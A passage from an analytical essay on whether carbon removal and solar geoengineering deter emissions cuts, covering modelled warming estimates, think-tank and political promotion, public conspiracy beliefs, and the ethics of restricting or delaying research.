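These totals would add 0.6 to 0.9 °C of warming at the middle estimate of the climate's sensitivity, 1.65 °C per trillion tonnes of carbon. If the climate is much more sensitive, the high total would add 1.4 °C.

To estimate substitution and failure, McLaren assumed that 70% of the removal in published scenarios replaces emissions cuts, and that all of it fails. For imagined offsets, he started with all the cuts costing more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide. He subtracted the emissions that a 1.5 °C target still allows and those that removal was supposed to cover, then assumed that governments and companies would make none of the remaining cuts.

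The assumption about expensive cuts affects the estimate most. Without imagined offsets, the additional warming would be about 0.1 to 0.6 °C at the middle sensitivity. The cost figures come from a 2007 IPCC report, written before wind and solar power became cheap, so fewer cuts may now cost more than $100. The worst case also requires removal projects to be built, cause rebounds, and then fail. McLaren accepts that the full combination may be unlikely. He leaves out possible benefits, such as cheaper capture equipment for factories, and says his findings are not an argument for stopping research on removal.

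Grant and colleagues modelled a narrower failure, in which planners always expect large-scale carbon removal within ten years and it never arrives. In their model, warming exceeds the temperature goals by 0.2 to 0.3 °C. This is close to the range of about 0.1 to 0.4 °C that McLaren's figures give for substitution and failure alone, so most of the difference between the two headline figures comes from effects that Grant and colleagues did not model.

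Later writers have sometimes made these results sound more like observations. *Beyond 'doing both'*, an opinion article completed in late 2025, cites both works to say that deterrence "could be causing" the world to exceed 1.5 °C by a further 0.3 to 1.5 °C. Neither work measured what any government had done, and the top of that range is slightly higher than McLaren's.

McLaren's main remedy is to set separate targets for cutting emissions and for removing carbon dioxide, so that success or failure in one does not change the other. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025) also recommend separate requirements in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*. Grant and colleagues found that removal would lower warming at the end of the century by up to 0.5 °C if it were added to emissions cuts. Separate targets, like the policy packages that Jebari and colleagues propose, work only if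 governments want to keep removal and emissions cuts apart.

### Could reflected sunlight enter the same plans?

In 2020 McLaren and Markusson predicted that if politicians kept demanding scenarios that met the Paris goals, modellers would have "little choice" but to include solar geoengineering. The demand has grown since then, as shown by the failed COP31 draft, which accepted that warming will pass 1.5 °C. But as of late 2026, no national climate plan, official emissions pathway or regulated carbon market seems to rely on solar geoengineering. Overshoot scenarios, in which warming passes a limit and later returns to it, rely on carbon removal to lower the temperature.

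Some academic models already include solar geoengineering. Emmerling and Tavoni, for example, added it to a cost-minimising model of the kind used to produce official scenarios. The obvious next step is to model the use that Hornigold and Allen describe, in which temporary cooling lowers the peak of a temperature overshoot. If an official body adopted such a scenario, a government could follow it and still plan higher emissions than before.

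Which technologies can help meet a climate target depends largely on how governments express it. Carbon removal helps to meet a target measured in tonnes of emissions, whereas reflecting sunlight helps only with a target measured in degrees of warming. Markusson, Buck and colleagues report in *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay* that by February 2024 net-zero pledges, which promise to balance remaining emissions with removal, covered nearly 90% of national emissions. A government could not honour such a pledge with stratospheric aerosols unless it first agreed on a rate for converting cooling into tonnes.

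A rough calculation shows the danger. Adding a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to today's air traps about 0.0017 watts per square metre. At Crutzen's figure of 0.75 watts per square metre of cooling for each million tons of sulphur, about 2.3 grams of sulphur in the stratosphere would cancel the warming from one tonne of carbon dioxide. His cost estimate implies a price of $25 per kilogram, so that sulphur would cost about six cents. But the cooling would last only a year or two, so someone would have to keep paying for generations.

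Markusson and colleagues point out that carbon removal credits replace emissions cuts unless regulators lower the emissions limit by the same amount. Suppose, with invented figures, that regulators let companies emit a total of 100 million tonnes a year. If the companies buy credits for removing another 10 million tonnes, they can emit 110 million. Removal is at least expensive enough to restrict how many credits companies buy. But if regulators accepted a year of cooling from solar geoengineering as equal to a tonne of emissions cuts, almost no company would find it worthwhile to cut emissions, and the carbon market could collapse.

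Make Sunsets, the small company whose balloons led to Mexico's ban, already sells credits of this kind, called "cooling credits", to private customers. No government counts them in its emissions accounts, so they could deter cuts only among customers who buy them instead of reducing their own emissions.

### Adaptation and earlier technological fixes

Supporters of research often cite adaptation as a precedent. In the 1990s, many people feared that discussing adaptation would undermine emissions cuts. SRM360 notes that it has since become an accepted part of climate policy.

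The acceptance of adaptation does not show that the fear of it weakening mitigation was wrong. In a letter in Issues in Science and Technology, a Harvard professor treats that acceptance as evidence that countries had cut emissions too little, which left them with more warming to adapt to. Global emissions kept rising as adaptation gained support, and nobody can observe what they would have been without that support. Adaptation is also unlikely to deter mitigation through modelled scenarios. A sea wall neither removes carbon dioxide nor lowers the global temperature, so modellers cannot use it to make a failing target look achievable.

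Wagner and Zizzamia trace the same worry through earlier American disputes. In 1966 the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, who popularised the idea of the "technological fix", suggested that nuclear-powered desalination could solve water shortages without persuading people to use less water. Supporters of Project Plowshare wanted to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions. The pesticide DDT saved lives but also harmed wildlife. Even national parks can create a moral hazard, because protecting distant wilderness makes it easier to neglect nature close to home.

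Wagner and Zizzamia also describe how discussing solar geoengineering could instead increase support for emissions cuts. Fear of radioactive fallout from bomb tests helped create the modern environmental movement, and Rachel Carson drew on that fear in 1962 to explain the dangers of DDT. They conclude that opponents of solar geoengineering should similarly use the subject to draw attention to climate change.

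These cases show how often people have raised the objection, but not how often it was right. For example, Wagner and Zizzamia do not measure whether the promise of desalination made anyone waste water. The reaction to fallout is the most useful precedent, but people could see atomic explosions and had reason to fear for their own health. An assumption deep in an energy model is unlikely to provoke a protest movement, so public alarm offers little protection against this kind of deterrence.

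### What would show that cuts had slowed?

*Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* (Carton, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers widely accept that deterrence occurs in modelled scenarios but disagree about whether it happens in reality. Those who study individuals tend to define it narrowly, while others look for it in political and economic institutions.

Markusson, Buck and colleagues introduce case studies that offer some early evidence of how institutions rely on carbon removal. One found that EU rules let governments count carbon absorbed by land against emissions from transport and other sectors. Another found that Danish climate policy relies heavily on biochar, a charcoal that farmers mix into soil, and this reliance makes it easier for livestock farming to continue as before. These studies identify decisions that permit higher emissions, but they do not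 establish how much governments would have cut emissions if they could not have counted on removal. Markusson, Buck and colleagues argue that deterrence is too bound up with the wider economy for a single piece of evidence to isolate it. They may be right, but their theory cannot be tested if every delay counts as confirmation.

Better tests are possible. If scientists sharply reduce their estimate of how much carbon dioxide BECCS could remove, a government that was relying on it should plan faster cuts or substitute another technology, and its planning papers would show which it chose. Researchers could also compare companies that are allowed to use removal credits with similar companies that are not, counting only the emissions from their own operations, before any credits. For coal plants approved as ready for carbon capture, official records might show whether regulators would otherwise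 have refused permission.

The clearest evidence that the prospect of solar geoengineering deters emissions cuts would be an official plan that allowed higher emissions than its earlier version because it now assumed future cooling. There would also be grounds for suspicion if a government replaced an emissions target in tonnes with a temperature target in degrees, especially if it was funding the technology. It would count against the objection if countries with large research programmes kept their targets in tonnes and cut emissions as fast as similar countries without such programmes.

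## Climate sceptics and fossil-fuel interests as promoters

Many critics expect that if a government planned on future cooling, the plan's defenders would be people who had opposed emissions cuts all along. *Geoengineering and the New Climate Denialism* (Steffen, 2009), published eight months before the Copenhagen climate summit, is an early and forceful statement of this fear. Alex Steffen, an environmental writer, argued that coal, oil and car companies had delayed regulation for decades by casting doubt on climate science. Once most Americans accepted the science, he thought, the companies and their allies needed a new argument for delay. They could now say that emissions cuts would wreck the economy and that waiting was safe because cheap cooling would be available.

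Fossil-fuel owners have a motive to promote geoengineering, since in Hartzmark and Shue's model the mere prospect of it makes their companies more valuable. Wagner and Merk are sure that vested interests will exploit the technology, but they do not see this as a reason to stop studying it. According to the public record, opponents of climate policy did take up the idea, some wanting cooling instead of emissions cuts and others wanting both.

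### Think tanks and economists

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, held the first of a series of conferences on geoengineering in June 2008. In the announcement, which Econlib (2008) quotes, AEI predicted that Congress would probably pass a climate law the next year, and said many scientists feared that emissions would not fall fast enough. On RealClimate (2009), a blog run by climate scientists, a critic named Steffen remarked that AEI now favoured a solution to a problem it had for years claimed did not exist. He added that ExxonMobil had given AEI $1.87 million and that its chief executive had served on AEI's board.

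AEI's writers did not openly propose to abandon emissions cuts. In a 2008 newspaper article, *Geo-engineering may give climate a chance*, Samuel Thernstrom of AEI called geoengineering a complement to a long-term move to a zero-emissions economy. He also complained that the Bush administration had declined to pursue the research. A year earlier, the administration had asked the IPCC to call such research "important insurance", so it seems to have valued the idea mainly as an argument.

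Lee Lane, who helped run AEI's geoengineering project, was more hostile to emissions limits. In his *Statement to the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming* (2009), he told a House committee that strict American limits would be self-defeating because they would give China and India even less reason to adopt their own. He recommended a modest, gradually rising carbon price and research on new technology, including geoengineering. After the Copenhagen summit produced only a nonbinding agreement, Lane called the UN approach "beyond repair" in *Climate engineering to cope with global warming* (2010) and said the world needed an alternative. He thought cooling might reduce the need for emissions limits in the short and medium term, but acknowledged that it could not prevent ocean acidification. In *Solar Radiation Management* (2013), Lane and Bickel describe the technology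 as a backup and supplement to existing policies. They also count a more gradual move to low-carbon energy as one of its benefits.

Lane therefore wanted to combine cooling with modest emissions cuts instead of making deep ones, which is roughly the optimal policy in models with a single planner. He may also have had a political purpose. According to Steffen, Lane advised the Bush administration in 2006 to promote geoengineering as one of several measures that would "block political momentum" towards a return to the Kyoto system. If Steffen quotes him fairly, Lane hoped the idea of geoengineering would help prevent a treaty long before anyone could use the technology.

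Other writers more plainly offered cooling as a substitute for cutting emissions. Steffen quotes Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute, who said that if governments had to do something about warming, geoengineering would be more cost-effective than emissions controls. A 2008 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, another free-market think tank, called for "treating the illness" rather than putting all effort into its cause. The economist Alan Carlin, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency for over 30 years, went furthest. In a 2007 passage that Clark quotes, he counted it as an advantage that reflecting sunlight "would allow continued growth of fossil fuel use". He also wanted research into a technological remedy for ocean acidification. Clark describes such views as rare in academic work.

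In September 2009 the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank founded by the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg, asked five economists, three of them Nobel laureates, to rank responses to global warming. They ranked whitening clouds over the sea first, energy research second and stratospheric aerosols third. According to Project Syndicate's *The Copenhagen Panic*, they judged global carbon taxes the worst option, because a tax that kept warming below 2 °C would cut world output by 12.9% in 2100 and cost 50 times as much as the damage it avoided.

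The economists recommended research on cooling as a short-term response and on carbon-free energy as a longer-term one, both in preference to taxing carbon. The centre's *Copenhagen Consensus on Climate* puts the cost of the measures they rated "good" or "very good" at about $110 billion a year. Their ranking depends heavily on the 12.9% figure. Grant and colleagues modelled a slightly stricter limit and put its cost at no more than about 3% of world income over the century. The 12.9% figure is for a single year, so the two are not directly comparable, but a much cheaper carbon tax would probably have ranked higher.

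A month after the panel met, the economist Steven Levitt and the journalist Stephen Dubner took a similar argument to a far larger audience. Their book *SuperFreakonomics* argued that piping sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere would be much cheaper than cutting emissions.

### Gingrich and the House hearing

Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, turned against emissions limits at about the time he was promoting geoengineering. In 2007, according to Grist, he said he would strongly support mandatory carbon caps with a trading system and tax incentives. In 2008 he said that geoengineering promised to address global warming "for just a few billion dollars a year". *Using geo engineering to combat global warming*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes the remark from the website Think Progress. That same year he made an advertisement with the Democratic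 leader Nancy Pelosi calling for action on warming.

In April 2009, Newt Gingrich told a House subcommittee that a Democratic bill to cap emissions would "punish the American people" with higher energy costs and lost jobs, according to AP's *Gingrich says climate bill will punish Americans* (2009). That June, a group he chaired launched television advertisements against the bill, partly with coal money, according to SEJ's *Gingrich Ad Uses GOP, Coal Money To Slam Climate Bill* (2009).

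Gingrich's change of mind looks like the one the objection predicts, but the reasons he gave in 2009 were prices and jobs, and he did not need geoengineering to make that case. Since 2007, the country had also gone into recession, and the caps had become the policy of a Democratic president he might hope to replace.

In November 2017, two subcommittees of the House science committee held a joint hearing, published as *Geoengineering*. The committee's chairman, Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican, most clearly presented solar geoengineering as a substitute for regulation. In his *Statement from Chairman Lamar Smith* (2017), he said the country should look to innovation instead of "unworkable and costly government mandates", and that some scientists thought reflecting sunlight could bring substantial benefits more cheaply than regulation. He also said that nobody yet knew enough about the technology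 to judge it.

Smith told the subcommittees that Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, had been asking him for the hearing for months. McNerney called emissions cuts "absolutely critical" and wanted research in case they proved insufficient. The engineer Douglas MacMartin, one of four expert witnesses, testified that every assessment of solar geoengineering had concluded that it could not replace emissions cuts. The American Institute of Physics reported that committee members supported research but urged caution about using the technology.

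Republican enthusiasm also came with little funding. Randy Weber, who chaired the energy subcommittee, said the government should consider funding field tests. But Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, pointed out that the Trump administration had proposed cutting 43% from the Energy Department programme that supports climate modelling, on which solar geoengineering research depends.

### How much the quotations prove

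Statements like these are anecdotes, and Steffen chose his to support an argument. One of them, from David Schnare of the Heartland Institute, compares geoengineering with relying "solely" on emissions cuts, which leaves room for doing both. Quotations can show that people made the argument but not how common it was. To measure that, a researcher could collect everything a group of think tanks published on climate over several years, count the texts that mention solar geoengineering, and record whether each presents it as a replacement for emissions cuts or an addition to them. Lobbying disclosures and research budgets would allow a similar count for fossil-fuel companies.

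Financial links can also be misleading. Common Dreams (2012) reported that Bill Gates and an oil-sands investor named Edwards held stakes in Carbon Engineering, David Keith's company, which works on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Their stakes were believed to be worth more than $10 million combined. Another of Edwards's companies planned to spend $25 billion on extracting oil in Alberta, so his investment in Carbon Engineering is evidence of an oil producer's interest in carbon removal, not in reflecting sunlight. Gates also funded research on large-scale climate interventions, including $375,000 a year to the climate scientist Ken Caldeira, but this does not mean that he opposes emissions cuts.

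Social media offers more systematic evidence, though of public discussion rather than lobbying. *Conspiracy spillovers and geoengineering* (Debnath, Reiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 814,924 English-language tweets from 2009 to 2021 and found that particular conspiracy theories influenced how people reacted to solar geoengineering. Another analysis classed 32% of tweets about stratospheric aerosol injection as conspiracy-related. Someone who met the subject on Twitter was therefore quite likely to see it described as a criminal conspiracy, which does little to promote it as a cheap alternative to emissions cuts.

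### The comparison with opioid painkillers

Supporters of research often compare solar geoengineering to a painkiller. A person with a bad back may reasonably take pills while physiotherapy slowly takes effect, and the world might likewise cool itself while emissions fall. Clark argues that this version of the comparison draws attention to the patient's choice and away from the people who profit from selling the pills.

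Her example is Purdue Pharma, which in 1998 sent more than 15,000 doctors a video about its opioid painkillers. In it, a construction worker said his medication let him return to work. Purdue was marketing the drugs for chronic pain as well as for short-term use after an injury. Patients who did not treat the cause of their pain could get worse and need more medication, which would increase sales. Opioids commonly cause drowsiness, and nine years later the worker died in a car crash after falling asleep at the wheel.

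Clark fears that people will accept solar geoengineering as temporary relief, then use it to justify a slower move away from fossil fuels. In one economic model she cites, the best policy with solar geoengineering would let the world emit roughly 600 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than the best policy without it, or about 15 years of today's emissions.

The comparison fits the fossil-fuel industry imperfectly, because oil companies sell the cause of the injury rather than the painkiller, as Purdue did. They are more like an employer who wants an injured labourer back at work. A company that sold cooling to governments would resemble Purdue more closely, since it would earn more the longer governments depended on its product. Investors are already backing one such start-up, Stardust.

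Clark thinks that everyone alive today, not only companies, might be tempted, because everyone could gain from slower emissions cuts. Excluding the oil industry from the debate would therefore not remove the temptation. She prefers to compare solar geoengineering to opioids because of its risks and uncertainties, although the economist Joseph Aldy suggested to her that medication for high blood pressure would be a fairer comparison.

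### Hostility on the American right

Since Smith's hearing, much of the American right has turned against solar geoengineering. Republicans made most of the recent proposals for state bans, and in July 2025 Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, introduced a federal bill to make weather modification a felony. Reason's *Marjorie Taylor Greene Is Dead Wrong About Outlawing Climate Geoengineering* (2025) reports that she wanted clean air and sunshine "just like God created it". She later held a hearing on the bill. Segall and Worthington, in *Some want to ban geoengineering research*, call it something of a first for a Republican to warn that human activity is altering the planet's health.

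The right is divided over solar geoengineering. Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes Greene's bill and calls the technology an "emergency backup plan". It warns that her allies and progressives may unite to ban the research. Its publisher, the Reason Foundation, earlier commissioned an essay that, as Steffen quotes it, recommended geoengineering "instead of draconian cutbacks" in greenhouse gases. The magazine's more recent description of the technology as a backup is closer to what most researchers say.

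Some of the hostility comes from people who believe spraying has already begun. Buck, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States*, asked 3,076 Americans whether their government was using aircraft to put chemicals into the air to counteract global warming. About 8% said this was completely true and 12.5% somewhat true. Half were unsure, and only 30% thought it false. Scientists have run only a few small outdoor experiments, and SRM360's *Facts and Myths* explains that satellites would detect injected aerosols before they could significantly affect the climate.

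Belief in a secret government "chemtrails" programme does not seem to have become more common. In a 2016 survey, 9% of Americans thought the claim completely true and at least another 19% thought it somewhat true. When Buck and colleagues asked a similar question, about 10% gave each answer. The earlier survey found no apparent difference between the parties, but Buck and colleagues found the belief more common among conservatives. The theory may therefore have become more concentrated among conservatives without gaining believers overall, which would help to explain why it now influences Republican legislation.

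Buck and colleagues also found a wide gap between the parties on research. Half of Democrats supported it and 26% opposed it, compared with 19% and 62% of Republicans. Belief in ongoing spraying explains only part of this opposition. Allowing for other differences, conservative ideology was more than twice as strongly associated with opposition to research as the belief that the government was already spraying to counter warming. Belief in chemtrails was associated with opposition almost as strongly as ideology was.

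Conspiracy beliefs could weaken support for emissions cuts. Buck and colleagues interviewed a Californian who had studied climate change for years but had come to think that chemicals from jet fuel were causing what the interviewee called "the supposed climate change". People who blame aircraft for warming have less reason to support a carbon tax. Publicity about geoengineering research might encourage this belief and so harm climate policy, even if nobody saw cooling as a substitute for emissions cuts. But this is a single interview, so it is unclear how common such reasoning is.

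More knowledge of solar geoengineering might reduce the political divide. The Centre for Climate Repair's *Political ideology and geoengineering* (2025) reports surveys in which political ideology mattered less among people more familiar with the technology. But people who choose to learn about it may already be less partisan, so teaching others might not have the same effect.

### Has promotion weakened any climate policy?

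None of these episodes shows that promoting solar geoengineering changed a climate policy. The American climate bill of 2009 is the most likely candidate, because it failed after several of the promoters had argued against it. But Gingrich campaigned against it on economic grounds, and Lane's main argument was that China and India would not follow. Neither argument depended on solar geoengineering. The American and Russian opponents of the Kyoto Protocol had also decided to oppose it before they took up the technology.

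Events since 2025 also indicate that American opponents of emissions cuts do not need the promise of cheap cooling to get the policies they want. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, was cutting green funding, citing energy prices, while a member of his party was trying to make solar geoengineering a crime.

Promotion might still influence people who accept that warming is dangerous but dislike regulation. Steffen's argument is strongest for this group, because an alternative plan lets a politician support delay without denying the science. Gingrich was such a politician in 2008, and so are legislators in many countries where outright denial would lose them votes. The effect would be hard to detect, since these politicians might ask for a weaker bill without ever mentioning geoengineering.

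Hostility on the right makes the original fear less likely to come true in the United States, at least for now. A Republican who offered cooling in place of emissions cuts would have to persuade voters who mostly oppose even studying it. Democrats are more open to the research, but they tend to support emissions cuts and would probably distrust a proposal from the Heartland Institute. Voters in the 2024 experiment strongly followed sources from their own party, so an argument for slower cuts might do more damage if it came from a politician or scientist Democrats already trusted.

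## Does the risk of misuse by others justify restricting research?

Researchers who study solar geoengineering generally say that it cannot replace emissions cuts. If a politician cites their work to justify slower cuts, the harm comes from a decision that the researchers did not make and may have advised against. Many critics still want to restrict the research because of this risk. The evidence from surveys, games and government policy that research deters emissions cuts is weak, but suppose that it does. The case for restriction then makes six claims:

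1. Research leads other people to cut emissions less.
2. The world ends up worse off as a result.
3. Researchers and their funders share responsibility for this, even though other people made the decision.
4. The prediction is reliable enough to act on.
5. A restriction would prevent much of the harm.
6. The harm prevented would outweigh the value of the knowledge lost.

### What would be wrong with cutting less

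The risk that others will misuse research does not by itself justify restricting it. Benjamin Hale's *Moral Hazards and Geoengineering* (2010) examined 15 versions of the moral hazard argument and found that each needs its own moral premise, which its supporters tend to leave out. For example, the complaint that countries will free-ride on each other's cooling needs a reason why each must do its fair share, and the complaint that people will keep their extravagant habits needs a reason why extravagance is bad once it stops doing damage. According to Winsberg's *A modest defense of scientific research into geoengineering strategies* (2020), Hale's later chapter, *The World that Would Have Been* (2012), also argues that none of these arguments shows that geoengineering should be off limits.

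Several of Hale's replies assume that geoengineering would remove the harm that emissions do, but it would remove only part of it. Critics can therefore object, without a theory of fairness or vice, that slower emissions cuts would leave later generations with more acidic oceans and a larger termination shock.

In *Ethical aspects of the mitigation obstruction argument against climate engineering research*, Morrow argues that smaller emissions cuts count against the research only if the whole mix of climate policies that follows is worse than the one governments would choose without further research. He thinks it is difficult to know in advance whether research would lead to a worse mix.

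Some people object for reasons that do not depend on outcomes. *Navigating the 'moral hazard' argument in synthetic biology's application* warns that opposition in principle can be presented as a moral hazard argument. Someone who thinks controlling the climate is arrogant would oppose it even if emissions kept falling, so evidence about emissions will not change their mind.

### Responsibility for other people's choices

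Someone who freely chooses to do harm bears most of the blame, but others may share it. A man who lends his car to an obviously drunk friend is partly to blame if the friend crashes, because he could foresee the crash and could easily have refused. The company that built the car also made the crash possible, but it knew nothing about this driver, and most of its customers drive sober.

Most geoengineering researchers are more like the carmaker. One paper on aerosol chemistry adds little to a politician's reasons for delay, and politicians have their own duty to use it honestly. Researchers become more like the man with the drunk friend if they exaggerate how well the technology would work or keep quiet while a company misquotes their results, but they can avoid both without stopping their research.

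Morrow similarly thinks researchers should take precautions against harm, since nobody knows whether research would cause any. The Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment's *A Talk By David Morrow* (2015) reports that he weighed the main objections to a modest research programme, including moral hazard, and concluded that further research was morally permissible.

Governments can less easily blame others for misuse, because a government that both funds the research and sets the emissions target would be misusing the results itself. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2010) makes a related point about whole generations in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, where he examines a popular case for research that he calls the "arm the future" argument. According to this argument, failure to cut emissions may leave later generations to choose between a climate catastrophe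 and geoengineering. Geoengineering would be the lesser evil, the argument goes, but they will be able to choose it only if scientists start serious research soon.

Gardiner objects that this treats the emergency as if it were a natural disaster, when the people proposing to prepare for it belong to the generation causing it. Someone who puts others in danger owes them more than a risky way out. He suggests that people alive today might owe their descendants a large compensation fund, or might have to take greater risks themselves. He also lists other ways to help, such as a crash programme to develop very cheap clean energy, a reserve of solar panels for emergencies, and an international programme for climate refugees. And if research encourages delay, it could help cause the emergency it was meant to prepare for.

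These objections show that research alone would not meet the present generation's obligations, but not that research is wrong. A government could pay for both research and all of Gardiner's alternatives. Research budgets are small next to the cost of cutting emissions, so the money would not displace much. Only his prediction that research would encourage delay could justify a restriction, and only if that prediction is right.

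### When new knowledge does harm

Scientists often answer calls for restriction by appealing to freedom of inquiry. Gardiner replies that adding to knowledge is not enough to justify a project. Nobody has much reason to fund a count of every blade of grass in Washington State's back gardens, and research into the cheapest way to commit genocide would be wrong however much anyone learned from it.

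The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave a more precise account of when people should oppose research. As Winsberg summarises it, Kitcher presumes in favour of free inquiry but makes an exception for research on whether biology explains why disadvantaged groups do worse in life. He argues that in a society with deep racism and sexism, people will overestimate evidence for a biological explanation and underestimate evidence against it. They will discriminate more after findings that support the explanation, but hardly any less after findings that contradict it. The research can therefore do these groups a great deal of harm and almost no good.

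Winsberg restates this using the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information can never, on average, make a decision worse from the decision-maker's point of view. The theorem does not apply if someone else will use the information and is likely to misread it, which is Kitcher's worry. Research can also do harm through the signal it sends, whatever it finds, and Winsberg puts moral hazard in this category.

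An example with invented figures shows how ignoring evidence can change the value of research. Suppose SAI has a 20% chance of making the world better off by 10 units and an 80% chance of making it worse off by 10. Without research, a sensible government would not use it, for a gain of 0. If research settled the question, the government would use SAI only in the good case, for an expected gain of 2. Now suppose there is a probability m that officials would ignore a bad finding and go ahead. The expected gain is then 2 − 8m, so the research does more harm than good if m is above 25%.

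Winsberg sees no reason to expect the lopsided response that Kitcher described. He is probably right about the public, which has no deep-seated prejudice in favour of geoengineering. But politicians who oppose emissions cuts have a motive to quote good news about cooling and ignore the bad. Unlike the victims in Kitcher's case, though, supporters of emissions cuts have well-organised campaigns that will publicise the bad news.

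Winsberg worries more about who does the research. He cites studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. About 90% of the government-funded experiments found significant toxic effects, and none of the industry-funded ones did. The difference could arise without fraud, because industry studies tended to use rats less sensitive to oestrogen, which the chemical mimics. Winsberg argues that public funding and shared standards would limit this kind of bias in geoengineering research. He points to GeoMIP, a project in which climate modellers run the same geoengineering simulations and compare their results.

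This is a good reason to prefer public research to private research, but Winsberg is more confident than his evidence allows. In his conclusion, he calls the evidence that public support would reduce bias "very strong". Earlier in the paper, he concedes that projects like GeoMIP might also lend legitimacy to biased work, and he only suspects that the benefit outweighs this harm.

He also dismisses deterrence too quickly. He calls the signal that research sends "largely irrelevant" because serious warming is likely whatever happens to climate policy in a few countries. But damage increases with each additional fraction of a degree, so a country that was going to miss its target anyway can still do harm by missing it by more.

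### The comparison with dangerous pathogens

The problem is more serious in biology. An experiment that makes a virus spread more easily may produce a method that a small group could copy, and a single release of the virus could kill people around the world. Many researchers who work on biological risks avoid mentioning even published papers of this kind because they don't want to draw attention to them.

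Withholding a method can prevent misuse when the method itself is dangerous, as in some virus research. The threat to emissions cuts comes from the belief that cheap cooling is on its way, which people can hold without understanding the science. Keeping results secret would not weaken that belief, and would hide the findings most likely to correct it. Campaigners and voters can also see a government weakening its climate policy and try to stop it, whereas a misused virus could spread before anyone noticed.

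The comparison works better for new ways of altering the weather. John Halstead gives an example in *The case for delaying solar geoengineering research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Keith has discussed a nanoparticle that might last much longer than ordinary aerosols and could in principle cause an ice age. Halstead doubts that it would make a practical weapon, but he fears that further research might uncover something worse. This would be a reason to keep particular designs secret, but not to stop studying how aerosols affect rainfall or the ozone layer.

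### Would a ban prevent the harm?

Protest can help stop an experiment. In 2011, British researchers put on hold an outdoor test for a project called SPICE, partly because environmental groups objected, and they never revived it. Disputes over intellectual property and the safety of the equipment also contributed, according to Winsberg. But interest in geoengineering continued to grow, and by the time he wrote, Cambridge University had announced a centre to study it.

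Politicians and companies could still misuse the idea after a national ban, because they already know about it and research would continue abroad or with private money. A worldwide ban would prevent more misuse, but countries would have to agree on it and check that others complied. C2G2's *Governance for a Ban on Geoengineering*, written by a supporter of a ban, accepts that a ban would itself need governance to implement and enforce it.

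In 2010, parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, adopted a decision against geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, with an exception for small, controlled scientific studies. Some official bodies now want to go further. According to Hartzmark and Shue, a UN Human Rights Council advisory committee recommended restricting outdoor experiments, and the German Environment Agency recommended prohibiting field experiments in principle.

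Rules for outdoor experiments might not cover the research most likely to encourage complacency, since some of the most optimistic findings have come from computer models. In one 2019 study that Winsberg describes, modellers simulated halving the warming from doubled carbon dioxide and found that fewer regions suffered than many scientists had expected. A ban on fieldwork would not stop people from citing such results, but it would prevent some of the measurements that could correct them. Outdoor tests may, however, attract attention out of proportion to their size. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* (2021) puts the planned Harvard release at about 1 kilogram of material.

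Some opponents are more worried that research will lead to deployment. *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* (O'Loughlin and Visioni, 2025) quotes a letter to The Guardian in which the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann warned that small trials could help develop a technology for someone like "Musk, Trump or Putin" to use. Gardiner adds that large projects gain momentum because people want to justify money already spent and the new institutions promote their own work. Winsberg, following the philosopher Daniel Callies, answers that drug companies abandon most treatments they investigate, and that Brazil and South Africa spent heavily on nuclear weapons research but are not nuclear powers today. These examples show that research does not always lead to deployment, but they do not show how often it does.

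A ban might even make reckless use more likely. Winsberg thinks the gravest danger is a single country acting alone, and that open international research would help governments agree on rules. As a precedent, he cites joint American and Soviet work on seismology during the Cold War, which helped make treaties limiting nuclear tests possible. The philosopher Megan Blomfield thinks research should wait for an agreement, because countries will agree more easily while they do not know whether they would gain or lose from the technology. Winsberg replies that some countries, such as the rich Gulf oil states, can already guess that they would gain.

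Hartzmark and Shue point out that even people who expect deployment to be a catastrophe have a reason to want research. A country suffering from extreme heat will compare deployment with continued warming, so to dissuade it, scientists would have to show that deployment would harm it more.

### A break-even calculation

The last three claims can be put together in a simple illustration. A restriction is worthwhile if

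chance of deterrence × harm × share of the harm that the restriction prevents > value of the knowledge lost.

"Harm" here means only the kind Morrow describes, where the world ends up worse off than it would have been without the research. Suppose, with invented figures, that the research has a 20% chance of deterring mitigation, that this would do 50 units of harm, and that the knowledge gained is worth 5 units.

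| Share of the harm prevented | Expected harm prevented | Knowledge lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 × 50 × 0.3 = 3 | 5 | Restriction loses |
| 0.5 | 0.2 × 50 × 0.5 = 5 | 5 | Break-even |
| 0.8 | 0.2 × 50 × 0.8 = 8 | 5 | Restriction wins |

The share of deterrence that a ban would prevent is the fraction that comes from continuing research, rather than from an idea politicians already know, multiplied by the fraction of that research the ban would stop. If half of the deterrence comes from new research and a ban stops 60% of it, the share is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. To reach 0.8, both figures would have to be about 90%. A ban in one country is unlikely to come close, and even a treaty could not undo the deterrence that comes from what people already know.

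None of these figures is known, and a critic who expects catastrophic harm could reasonably use a number much larger than 50. With 100 units of harm, even a ban that prevents only 30% of it does more good than harm, by 6 to 5. But if deployment could be catastrophic, research that helped prevent a reckless attempt would also be worth far more than 5. The formula also leaves out the possibility that research weakens mitigation deterrence by exposing the technology's flaws, in which case a ban would add to the harm.

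### Delaying research

A delay would lose less knowledge than a ban if scientists could do the same work later. If waiting lost only 1 of the 5 units of knowledge but still prevented 3 units of harm, the delay would be worthwhile, although the ban would not.

Halstead argues in a forum post that no one could use solar geoengineering until every major power agreed, because people everywhere would blame the programme for bad weather. Russia might gain from moderate warming, so it would have little reason to agree early. He therefore expects no deployment until warming reaches roughly 4 °C, which would take at least 50 years even in the IPCC's highest emissions scenario. If emissions cuts kept failing, scientists could start work in earnest around 2050 and still have at least 20 years to prepare.

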